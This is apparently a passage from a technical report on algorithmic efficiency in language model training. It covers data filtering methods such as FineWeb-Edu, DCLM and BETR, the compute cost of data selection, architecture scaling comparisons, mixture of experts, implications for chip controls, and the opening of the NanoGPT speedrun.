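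On ARC, a test of school science, a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 350 billion tokens scored 57% with FineWeb-Edu and 46% with FineWeb. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, the scores were 37% and 33%. With FineWeb-Edu, the model reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while the next-best open dataset needed about 300 billion for a similar score. That would be a compute-equivalent gain of about 8, but these scores are not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The model trained on FineWeb without the Edu filter was also generally better at predicting ordinary web pages and posts from Reddit and Twitter.

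*DataComp-LM* (DCLM, 2024) ran a data selection contest in which every entrant had the same pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, the same training recipes and the same 53 tests, so that only the choice of data could differ. The organizers' own entry kept 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the pool. Its final step scored the remaining pages with fastText, a simple classifier based on the words and word pairs in a page, and kept the top 10%. The classifier's examples of good text were posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in plain terms and a synthetic collection of questions and answers for chatbots. This method beat several more elaborate ones, including having a language model grade the pages.

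A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the result scored 64% on MMLU. It performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3 8B while using 15% as much training compute. This 6.6-fold reduction overstates what the data contributed, because Meta trained its small models far past the compute-optimal length, where further tokens add little. A model that stops much earlier can come close even without better data. A later section describes replications of GPT-2 that benefit from data of this kind.

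### Matching pages to tests

DCLM's organizers found their good examples by trying candidates and checking the test scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) introduced a method called benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), which aims at the tests directly:

1. An embedding model turns more than 14,000 practice questions from ten standard tests, and 10 million web pages, into vectors. Texts with similar content get similar vectors.
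2. Each question ranks all the pages by similarity. A page's score is the best rank that any question gives it.
3. A fastText classifier learns to tell the top 10% of these pages from the rest.
4. The classifier scores the whole pool, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring pages, by default 10% of the tokens.

Using each page's best rank matters because a page about boiling water, for example, may help with one question and be irrelevant to the other 14,000. When the researchers scored pages by their average relevance instead, the models' mean accuracy fell from 62.2% to 58.2%.

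The BETR researchers trained 53 models on each of 11 datasets, with 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters and up to 152 billion tokens. For each dataset, they fitted a curve of accuracy against training compute, then compared how much compute two datasets need for the same accuracy. On average over the ten tests, BETR had a compute-equivalent gain of 4.7 over data that had not been filtered by a classifier. The gain was the same on both data pools, DCLM's and Nemotron-CC, which includes 1.9 trillion tokens of pages rewritten by a language model. Both pools had already been through rule-based cleaning, so the figure covers only the final filtering step.

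Compared with DCLM's own filter, the gain was 1.8 on DCLM's pool and 2.5 on Nemotron-CC, or 2.1 overall. Leaked answers do not explain the result, because choosing data to target the practice questions worked as well as targeting the real test questions, and removing pages that overlapped with the tests lowered mean accuracy by only 0.2 points.

### What the gain depends on

The average hides a wide spread. These are compute-equivalent gains over no filtering on Nemotron-CC:

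| Test | Subject | DCLM's filter | BETR aimed at 39 other tests | BETR aimed at these tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | School science | 3.2 | 6.1 | 10.4 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical tasks | 0.9 | 0.4 | 9.5 |
| MMLU | Exams in many subjects | 3.3 | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| HellaSwag | How a scene continues | 1.1 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| WebQuestions | Short factual questions | 1.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Winogrande | What a pronoun refers to | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
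| All ten tests | | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.7 |

On DCLM's pool the range was even wider, from 1.3 on WebQuestions to 17.9 on ARC-Easy. Part of the spread comes from differences in what the tests measure. Facts about school science are concentrated in certain pages, which a filter can find. But models learn to work out what a pronoun refers to from almost every kind of text, so training on a small set of selected pages doesn't speed that up much.

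With the same method and data pool, BETR's gain on PIQA depended on which tests it targeted. The gain was 9.5 when it targeted PIQA and the nine other tests, but 0.4 when it targeted 39 different tests. A gain of 0.4 means that the filtered data needed 2.5 times as much compute as unfiltered data.

The researchers also evaluated larger runs, with 7 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on tests the filter had not targeted. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of models trained on data from DCLM's pool.

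| Data | Ten standard tests | 39 other tests |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 63.3 | 44.2 |
| DCLM's filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| BETR aimed at the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| BETR aimed at the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |

Aiming the filter at the ten standard tests raised the average on those tests by 3.2 points but did not raise it on the others. On Nemotron-CC the same filter helped on the other tests, but less than DCLM's filter. So a gain measured on the tests a filter was aimed at comes partly from the selected data's similarity to those tests. BETR reached 3.0 and 3.1 on the ten tests when aimed at the 39 others, and these figures are better estimates of a general gain. Even they may be somewhat high, since both groups of tests consist largely of short questions with definite answers.

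An average over standard tests probably overstates how much filtering helps with abilities that nobody targeted, but it understates the gain for a developer who wants one narrow skill. When BETR targeted only TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, a model's score on that test rose from 33.7% to 48.8%. The score was 40.4% when BETR targeted all ten tests. Targeting only TriviaQA gave an average of 58.7% over the ten tests, 3.6 points lower than targeting all of them.

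### How strict a filter should be

Filtering throws away data, a drawback that is hard to see in small experiments. How much this matters depends on whether the developer is short of compute or data. A developer with limited compute can train on only a fraction of the available text, so every poor page takes the place of a better one. If data is limited, the good pages run out, and the developer has to repeat them or use worse ones. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) reports that earlier experiments found up to about four passes over the same text to be almost as good as new text, after which the benefit falls quickly.

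The best filter becomes looser with more compute even before the data runs out. The BETR researchers compared keeping 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of Nemotron-CC, always assuming enough text for a single pass. Keeping 3% was best at 10^20 FLOP, 10% at around 10^22 and 30% at 10^23. They fitted the formula

best percentage to keep ≈ 4 × 10^−5 × C^0.25,

where C is training compute in FLOP. On DCLM's pool the exponent was only 0.14, and the predicted best share at 10^23 FLOP was 10%. Taken literally, the two fits reach 100%, where no filter is best, at about 4 × 10^25 and 10^30 FLOP. Such a large disagreement suggests that neither is reliable far beyond the measured range. The best share also rose more slowly when the researchers kept model size fixed and only added tokens, as developers of small commercial models tend to do.

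The advantage also shrank in their larger runs. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 140 billion tokens from DCLM's pool scored 56.0% on average without a filter and 62.3% with BETR. With ten times as many tokens, the gap fell from 6.3 points to 3.2. Part of that drop comes from MMLU, on which the unfiltered model was still close to guessing in the shorter run. A smaller accuracy gap also doesn't necessarily mean a smaller compute-equivalent gain, because scores rise more slowly in longer runs.

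### When no filter is best

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied what happens when compute is plentiful and data is scarce. They drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from DCLM's pool and treated each sample as the whole web. They then trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered versions of the samples, for as many passes as helped. They measured loss on three collections of relatively clean text, including FineWeb-Edu, a choice that should, if anything, favor the filtered data.

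The comparison on the smallest sample covered five filters. The loosest, which only requires a few common English words, kept 50% of the tokens. The rules of an earlier dataset, RefinedWeb, kept 13%, and DCLM's full procedure kept 2.1%. For the smallest model, training on the unfiltered sample never matched training on most of the filtered ones, but for models with 330 million parameters or more, it eventually gave better results than all five.

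DCLM's filter was at a disadvantage in this test because it kept only 2.1% of the 670 million tokens, or 14 million. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 100 million DCLM-filtered tokens. The unfiltered sample was then less than seven times as large as the filtered one, but it still gave better results with enough training.

The point at which unfiltered data wins moves quickly as the pool grows. For a model with 1 billion parameters, compared with RefinedWeb's rules:

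| Unfiltered pool | Left after RefinedWeb's rules | Passes before the unfiltered pool wins | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 billion tokens | 0.09 billion | About 1 | 4 × 10^18 |
| 2 billion | 0.26 billion | About 3 | 4 × 10^19 |
| 10 billion | 1.3 billion | About 10 | 6 × 10^20 |

Reaching the crossing point took 150 times as much compute with a pool 15 times as large. Larger models reached it in fewer passes, and a model with 80 million parameters had no crossing point on the 10-billion-token pool.

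From such crossing points, Mohri and colleagues extrapolated to the full 240-trillion-token crawl and found that unfiltered data would outperform filtered data at about 10^30 FLOP. That is 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs, around 5 × 10^26 FLOP. They reached the 10^30 figure both by assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and by assuming four passes over the data. At that scale, the two assumptions imply very different runs, the first with about 17 trillion parameters and some 40 passes over the crawl, the second with about 170 trillion parameters. The full crawl is also 24,000 times larger than the largest pool in the experiments, and the extrapolation covers only RefinedWeb's rules, not DCLM's filter or BETR.

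Some kinds of bad text do little harm to large models and can even help them. Mohri and colleagues added pages with their words in random order to the smallest sample. Small models got worse, but a model with 330 million parameters did better with the extra pages than without them, even when the scrambled pages contained twice as many tokens as the sample. Words such as "France" and "Paris" still appear together in a scrambled page, and a large enough model can learn from that without confusing the page with normal text. Random strings of letters also did little lasting damage to large models. The researchers expect false statements to be more harmful because they look like good text. In a small check on four MMLU subjects, however, pages that supported the right answer outnumbered pages that contradicted it by more than ten to one.

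Duplicates weaken the extrapolation. A random sample of 670 million tokens contains few of them, but the full crawl contains many, and strict deduplication cut FineWeb from 36 to 4 trillion tokens. The full crawl therefore offers less new text than its size suggests, so the unfiltered data might need more compute to win than the extrapolation implies, or might lose. Mohri and colleagues do not expect duplicates to change their general conclusion. Their experiments also leave out mixture-of-experts models and any training after the first stage, and the pool predates most AI-generated web pages.

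In at least one experiment, by contrast, the larger model gained more from a strict filter. Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025), in *Curió-Edu 7B*, continued training existing models on Portuguese text. The 7-billion-parameter model did better with two passes over 10 billion educational tokens than with one pass over 100 billion general ones, scoring 37.6 against 34.6 on a collection of Portuguese tests. At 1.1 billion parameters, the larger corpus was slightly better, with 14.4 against 13.7. But two passes are well within the range where repetition does little harm, so the good text had not run out, and both models had already learned a lot from earlier training. The result is a reason to doubt that larger models always need looser filters, but it does not contradict the finding about scarce data.

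### Where good data runs out

A rough calculation shows which developers face which problem. Compute-optimal training uses about 20 tokens per parameter, so a run on D tokens takes 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D² FLOP. With four passes over each dataset, the limits are as follows:

| Dataset | Tokens | Largest compute-optimal run with four passes (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| BETR's top tenth of Nemotron-CC | 0.63 trillion | 2 × 10^24 |
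| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 trillion | 8 × 10^24 |
| DCLM | 3.8 trillion | 7 × 10^25 |
| FineWeb | 15 trillion | 1 × 10^27 |

Many developers train small models for much longer. At 600 tokens per parameter, a ratio Mohri and colleagues take from the Chinese model DeepSeek V4, the limits are 30 times lower. But large companies also have books, code, their own crawls and synthetic text, which the table doesn't include.

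A developer training a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens uses about half a percent of DCLM's dataset, so it can use a very strict filter. The gains of 3 to 5 come from experiments at about this scale. A developer planning a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would exhaust DCLM's dataset long before the run ended, and would have to accept lower-quality pages or find other sources. The gain from any fixed filter is therefore likely to shrink for the largest runs. Large developers can loosen the filter as they grow, but on the evidence so far they have little reason to drop it entirely, because runs of 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP are still far below the projected point where the raw crawl beats even simple filtering rules.

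### The cost of choosing

The gains above leave out the compute used to choose the data, which sometimes exceeds the compute used for training. Running a model over text takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a third of the compute needed to train on it. Suppose a developer scores 200 billion tokens with a 1-billion-parameter model and trains another model of that size on the best 20 billion. Scoring takes 2 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^11 = 4 × 10^20 FLOP. Training takes 6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^10 = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a third as much.

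In general, the cost of scoring relative to training is

(size of scoring model ÷ size of trained model) ÷ (3 × share of tokens kept).

If this ratio is r, a compute-equivalent gain of G shrinks to G/(1 + r). In the example r is 3.3, so a gain of 4.7 would become 1.1. For a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same scoring model and the same share of the data kept, r is about 0.05 and the gain would still be 4.5. Data selection that uses a lot of compute is therefore mainly a problem for small developers.

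They could instead use a fastText classifier like BETR's, which needs a few hundred operations per word. Scoring 200 billion tokens with it takes less than 10^14 FLOP, a few million times less than with the 1-billion-parameter model. In BETR, the data fastText chose led to slightly better models than the data chosen by a 302-million-parameter language model, even though fastText was worse at predicting which pages ranked highly (75% correct against 82%). *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* does not explain why. BETR uses its more compute-intensive embedding model on less than 0.1% of the pool.

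The compute needed to select data varies just as widely in fine-tuning, where developers adapt a finished model with a smaller set of examples. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) lists 10^8 FLOP for simple word matching, 4.4 × 10^16 for comparing embeddings, 1.5 × 10^18 for scoring examples by a language model's loss and 8.3 × 10^18 for computing a gradient for every example.

*When Data Selection Pays for Itself* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that count the compute used to select data. It distinguishes two comparisons. Giving both sides the same training compute tests which data is better, while giving them the same total compute, including selection, tests whether selecting was worthwhile. The answers can differ, as they did in the fine-tuning study above. The more compute-intensive selection methods did better when training compute was equal, but the less intensive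 ones did better at small and medium total budgets. Extrapolating from smaller models, the study estimated that scoring by loss is worthwhile only when the trained model is about five times as large as the scoring model, and the gradient method only at about ten times.

The size of the selected set matters too. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) notes that selection takes a lot of compute when the pool is much larger than the set a developer keeps. One of its methods runs a model over every candidate. As Luo and colleagues read the results, that method was worth the compute only once the selected set reached about 326,000 examples.

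They also show that selection uses less compute than training on the whole pool if ρ < 1 − α, where α is the share of the pool's tokens that the model still trains on and ρ is the compute used for selection divided by the compute needed to train on the whole pool. In the example with 200 billion tokens, α is 0.1 and ρ is one third, so selection and training together use 43% of the compute needed to train on the whole pool. The condition is easy to meet, but training on a random tenth of the pool would use only 10%. Selection has to produce a better model than random data would with the same total compute, and comparing compute alone can't show whether it does.

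Some methods still save compute in ordinary pretraining after selection is counted. MATES, which keeps choosing new data during training, needed only 43% of the compute, including selection, to match a 1-billion-parameter model trained on random data, a net gain of 2.3 times. Selection took 22% of the total compute for a 410-million-parameter model and 12% for the larger one, so its share again fell with model size. D4, which removes near-duplicates and diversifies the remaining data, saved about 4,300 GPU hours of training on a 6.7-billion-parameter model and used 888 GPU hours for embeddings.

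A developer can also spread the compute used for scoring over several models. A page's quality score is useful for any model, while a gradient score depends on a particular model and task and may need to be recomputed when either changes. Scoring all of FineWeb for educational value took 6,000 H100 hours. That is more than twice what it takes to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 350 billion tokens at 40% utilization, but only about 0.1% of the 4.4 million hours for the 70-billion-parameter example at the start. FineWeb-Edu is public, so a small developer can download it instead of scoring the pages itself.

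## Controlled training runs: architecture and scale

Changes to a model's design and training recipe can also lower the compute needed to reach a given loss. In experiments on small models, most of these changes save less than half the compute, but a few appear to save far more in large models. The fullest evidence comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who revised many of their 2025 figures in the current version of their paper.

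The controlled training runs were of two kinds, ablations and scaling experiments. In an ablation, researchers take a complete training recipe, remove or replace one component, train the model again and compare how much compute the two versions need to reach the same loss. In a scaling experiment, they train a family of models of increasing size with each recipe and compare how steeply the loss falls as compute grows. An ablation measures the gain at only one model size, so a scaling experiment is needed to find out whether larger models gain as much.

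### Replacing one component at a time

For the ablations, Gundlach and colleagues used a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and 20 training tokens per parameter. They tried several learning rates for each variant and compared compute at a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that all the variants reached. At that loss, a model typically assigns the correct next token a probability of about 0.5%, so these models are very weak.

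| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing before each part of a layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of standard layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | Under 1.05 |

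Normalization keeps the numbers inside the model in a stable range, and position encoding provides the attention layers with the order of the tokens. The activation function is the simple nonlinear step inside each feed-forward layer.

Multiplying these gains overstates their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer by returning the normalization, position encoding, activation function and schedule to roughly their 2017 form. Based on the product of the individual gains, the modern transformer should need 3.55 times less compute than the retro one, but the measured gain was 1.33 times. They also compared the modern transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size memory. The product of the individual gains for that comparison was 21.7 times, but the measured gain was 7.9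 times.

The researchers suggest this is because components from the same era work better together. A Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping it in would exaggerate how much engines have improved. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, however. The measured figures come from curves fitted to many model sizes, but when the researchers compared the training curves of individual models, the modern transformer's gain was 2.7-fold over the retro version and 5.9-fold over the LSTM.

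### The same methods at two sizes

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) distinguish methods that help at every scale from methods that help mainly when compute is plentiful. They tested several of each with nanoGPT, a compact open-source program for training models like GPT-2. They trained every model for 50,000 steps and calculated a method's gain by dividing 50,000 by the number of steps the modified model needed to match the unmodified model's final loss. If the modified model never reached that loss, they compared the two models at the modified model's best loss.

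| Method | Gain, about 50 million parameters | Gain, about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The combined gain was about 3.5 for the smaller model but only about half that for a model twice the size. This fits poorly with the claim that these methods work equally well at every scale, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The combined gain was also close to the product of the three individual gains (3.65 for the smaller model), unlike in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, possibly because Sanderson and colleagues added methods to a bare baseline instead of removing them from a complete training recipe.

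Multi-query attention and sparse attention made the smaller model less efficient and left the larger one's efficiency roughly unchanged. Multi-query attention lets all attention heads share one set of keys and values, mainly to save memory when people use the finished model. In sparse attention, each token attends to only some earlier ones, which is meant mainly to reduce the computation needed to process very long texts.

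The figures for the larger model are hard to reconcile. Its lowest loss with sparse attention was 3.418, clearly better than the plain model's 3.542. By the paper's definition, that should give a gain above 1, but the table reports 0.96. Sparse attention may therefore have helped the larger model more than the table suggests, which would fit the researchers' argument better.

### Why a gain can grow with compute

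Gundlach and colleagues' scaling experiment covers more sizes, with transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million, trained on texts of 128 tokens. Even a perfect model can't predict text with certainty, so they subtracted an estimated minimum loss of 1.9 from the measured losses and fitted a power law to the rest.

Suppose that the loss above this minimum is A × C^(−α) for the old design and B × C^(−β) for the new one, where C is training compute. If the old design needs compute C to reach some loss and the new one needs C′, then

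A × C^(−α) = B × C′^(−β).

Solving for C′ gives

C′ = (B/A)^(1/β) × C^(α/β),

and the compute-equivalent gain is

C/C′ = (A/B)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β).

If the slopes α and β are equal, the exponent of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If β is larger, the gain grows with compute as long as both power laws hold.

The fitted slopes were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer, so the exponent is 1 − 0.067/0.093 ≈ 0.28. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the transformer's gain by about 1.9. Measured against the transformer's own compute, the exponent is 0.093/0.067 − 1 ≈ 0.39, and each tenfold increase multiplies the gain by about 2.4.

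The researchers report a 7.9-fold gain at a loss 3.4 above the minimum and a 29-fold gain at a loss 2.5 above it. The slopes account for the difference. To go from the higher loss to the lower, the LSTM needs (3.4/2.5)^(1/0.067) ≈ 98 times as much compute, and the transformer (3.4/2.5)^(1/0.093) ≈ 27 times as much. The gain should therefore grow by a factor of 98/27 ≈ 3.6, and 7.9 × 3.6 is about 28.

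Even the figure of 29 seems to involve some extrapolation beyond the measurements. The largest LSTM run took about 10^17 FLOP, estimated at 6 FLOP per parameter per token, but the fitted curve reaches the lower loss only at about 8 × 10^17 FLOP.

Most of the other changes did not alter the slope much. The retro transformer's slope was 0.089, close to the modern one's 0.093, and replacing AdamW with plain gradient descent also made little difference.

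### From Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any extra compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, the model should be 5.5 times as large and be trained on only 1.8 times as many tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the Chinchilla paper, concluded from more than 400 training runs that model size and the number of tokens should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each.

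One of the paper's three methods was to fit a formula for loss with a separate term for each shortage. With N parameters and D tokens,

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, was trained on 300 billion tokens. In the loss formula, its parameter term is 0.05 and its data term is 0.25, so limited data added far more to its loss than limited size did. Chinchilla used about the same compute to train a model a quarter of the size on more than four times as many tokens. Its terms are 0.08 and 0.16, which makes its predicted loss 0.06 lower. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, over 7 points more than Gopher. According to the formula, a compute-optimal model could have matched Gopher's loss with about a quarter of Gopher's compute.

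The familiar ratio of 20 tokens per parameter also follows from a formula of this kind. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) starts from the case in which both exponents are about 0.35. The best ratio then doesn't depend on compute and equals (B/A)^(1/0.35), where A and B are the numerators of the parameter and data terms. This is 20 if B is about 2.85 times A. With the exponents 0.34 and 0.28, the best ratio would rise by about a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute.

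Gundlach and colleagues treat the formula as correct and calculate how much compute a developer wastes by following Kaplan's split. The gain from switching is scale-dependent, but the cause is a growing imbalance between size and data, not a different slope. Their equation gives these values:

| Compute under Kaplan's split (FLOP) | Gain from Chinchilla's split |
|---|---|
| 10^19 | 1.0 |
| 10^20 | 1.2 |
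| 10^22 | 3.4 |
| 10^24 | 18 |

A developer experimenting at 10^19 FLOP would have had no reason to notice the mistake. It is unclear which developers followed Kaplan's advice, so the table shows the possible compute saving, not what any particular company gained.

### What the two changes add up to

According to a statistical estimate from released models, the total efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 was 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a smaller gain of about 3,360-fold by extrapolating their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the training compute of a typical notable model in 2023.

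| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of the total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer with Kaplan's split | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total gain. The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply, so a factor of 100 counts twice as much as a factor of 10. The remaining 6.5-fold difference from the statistical estimate could come from better data, better tokenizers, methods that the experiments missed or errors in the fitted slopes.

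At 10^16 FLOP, the same changes together improve efficiency only about 20-fold. That is less than chips improved over a decade, if Moore's law is taken as a 32-fold gain. A small developer therefore benefited much less from a decade of new methods than the total for large models suggests.

The calculation also makes annual rates of algorithmic progress hard to interpret. Suppose developers invent nothing new and train the same kind of transformer with more compute each year, at the historical growth rate of 4.1 times per year. Their models would become 63% more efficient every year relative to an LSTM, but no more efficient relative to an ordinary transformer.

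### Can small models support the extrapolation?

The largest training runs in the experiment took 1 or 2 × 10^17 FLOP by the usual rule, so the 2023 figure is an extrapolation of about five orders of magnitude. Small errors in the slopes become large errors in the total over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the slopes 25% smaller or larger and kept the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total of 3,360 fell to 485 or rose to 35,860. When they changed the slopes without fixing a measured point, the total ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the total in every case, so that result is much more robust than the total.

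Kaplan's mistake shows how an exponent measured on small models can mislead. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the mistake and then removed its causes one at a time. Before any corrections, the best model size on one dataset grew as C^0.84, where C is training compute. The exponent fell to 0.71 when they counted the operations of the model's last layer, which are a large part of the total in small models, and to 0.60 when they also shortened the warmup, an initial period with a low learning rate that had taken up too much of the small models' training. After they also tuned the batch size and optimizer for each model size, the exponent was 0.50, as the Chinchilla researchers had found.

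Better tuning lowered the loss of their small models considerably and that of their large ones only slightly, so uneven tuning can easily produce a difference in slope unrelated to the architecture. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture, and their transformer slope of 0.093 agrees with the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that they cite from Porian and colleagues. The Chinchilla paper's slope was 0.154, with different data and a different tokenizer. The LSTM slope has no comparable check, because few researchers have studied how LSTMs scale. If the largest LSTMs were poorly tuned, the comparison would overstate how fast the transformer's advantage grows with scale.

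The modern and retro transformers raise a similar problem. Their slopes of 0.093 and 0.089 are nearly the same within the experiment, and Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain between them as constant. But if the difference in slope were real, the gain would grow from 1.33 to about 2.2 over five orders of magnitude.

Older results provide a rough check at larger scale. Sanderson and colleagues compared the compute figures in the original transformer paper with those of earlier translation systems and estimated a 20- to 50-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues' curves imply a gain of about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. These estimates are of the same order of magnitude, although at least one of the earlier systems was a set of convolutional networks rather than an LSTM.

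The reconstruction also leaves out many recent methods. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, broadly accepts the reconstruction and guesses that other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than a tenfold gain. A commenter on the essay objected that Gundlach and colleagues tested six innovations, while recent models use dozens of others, such as the Muon optimizer. One of the paper's authors replied that the paper is only meant to explain progress up to the first half of 2023.

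### Mixture of experts

Mixture of experts is the most important architectural change that neither group tested. In each layer, a small router scores the alternative feed-forward blocks, or experts, for every token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores. The model can store knowledge in all its experts, although each token uses only a few. Developers have to spread tokens about evenly across the experts, since one that rarely receives tokens learns little.

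Gundlach and colleagues take a constant twofold gain for mixture-of-experts from earlier studies. Sanderson and colleagues estimate a gain of 7 to 11 times and class the method among those that need scale. Their upper figure comes from comparing the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, with those used for the largest Llama 3 model. The two models also differed in chips, data and much else.

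Researchers have also disagreed about whether the gain grows or shrinks with scale. *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022) found that the gain shrinks as models get larger, though it predicted some benefit even beyond 900 billion parameters. That study trained every model on the same number of tokens, so the larger ones saw too little text. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, varied the amount of text and the size of the experts. They estimated a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP and a more than 40-fold gain beyond 10^25. The second figure is a long extrapolation, since their models had at most 3.7 billion parameters in total.

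In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models and predicted an efficiency gain of more than 7 at 10^22 FLOP for a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3% of its experts for each token. They tested this in a larger run by training a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute. This is the best evidence that the constant gain of 2 is too low, at least for recent designs. However, neither model was compute-optimal, as both were trained on far more than 20 tokens per active parameter.

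In Tian and colleagues' formula, the gain for such a model grows by about 25% with each tenfold increase in compute. Krajewski and colleagues' figures imply about 15%. Both rates are slower than the growth in the transformer's gain over the LSTM, which roughly doubles over the same increase. In theory, the gain need not grow at all. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions under which extra experts mainly change the constants in a scaling law rather than the exponents.

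These gains are measured only in operations and don't account for hardware limits. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, found that for a fixed number of FLOP, loss kept falling as the share of inactive parameters rose, up to the highest share they considered, 98.5%. But a sparser model needs more memory and more communication between chips, which lowers utilization. They calculated the best design for four servers of B200 chips running for five days. Models with more than 96% of their parameters inactive could not complete the planned number of operations in time. A less sparse model reached a loss 0.031 lower than the sparsest one because it could process more text in that time.

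Mixture of experts therefore helps a developer trying to stay under a FLOP threshold more than one short of memory or fast connections between chips. Export controls that restrict chip memory or the speed of those connections can reduce the gain.

### What this means for hardware controls

Both groups conclude that the largest gains have come from methods that work best with a lot of compute. Sanderson and colleagues stress that hardware controls are not enough, since developers with few chips can still benefit from methods that work at every scale. They want governments to track algorithmic research as well as chips. They also expect controls to slow the most important advances, because developers need large training runs to test and refine them.

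Gundlach and colleagues put more weight on this second effect. If most gains depend on scale, limits on compute would slow algorithmic progress too, and new methods would mostly benefit whoever has the most compute. Methods that depend on scale are also harder to find with small experiments, because their advantage may not be visible there.

The experiments give only modest support to the idea that better components could make up for a lack of chips. The measured combined gains are factors of 1.3 to 3.5, all from very small models, and developers everywhere already use most of these components. The experiments provide little evidence about how quickly anyone will find more.

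A new scale-dependent method could widen the gap between developers. Suppose one developer has 100 times as much compute as another, and both replace the transformer with a design whose advantage over it grows with scale as quickly as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM did. The gap would grow from 100 times to 100^1.39, or about 600 times, measured by the compute an ordinary transformer would need to match each developer's results. The developer with less compute would still benefit, as long as its training runs were large enough for the new design to outperform the transformer.

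Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) applies the same reasoning to caps on training compute. If most past gains depended on growing compute, a fixed cap should hold back capabilities for longer than the historical rate of algorithmic progress suggests. Forethought is more skeptical of plans that let training runs grow while trying to hold back new methods. As compute increases, even a poor implementation of a strongly scale-dependent method beats the old method by a wide margin, so researchers are likely to find it anyway. Forethought cautions that the clear evidence is about loss in the main training run. It thinks reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, but no one has measured that gain as a function of compute.

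## Public speed contests

Controlled experiments test methods that researchers picked in advance, while in a public speed contest anyone can try any method and entrants keep whatever works. In the best-known contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, people train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as they can on eight H100s. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from 45 minutes to 6.7 seconds, publishing the code for each record. The speedrun provides the most detailed public account of algorithmic progress, but it covers only one small size of model.

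### Rules and records

The target is a loss of 3.28 on test pages from FineWeb. At that loss, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 4%. The target comes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who in 2024 trained a copy of GPT-2 Small, the 124-million-parameter version of OpenAI's 2019 language model. His run took 45 minutes on eight H100s and became the contest's baseline.

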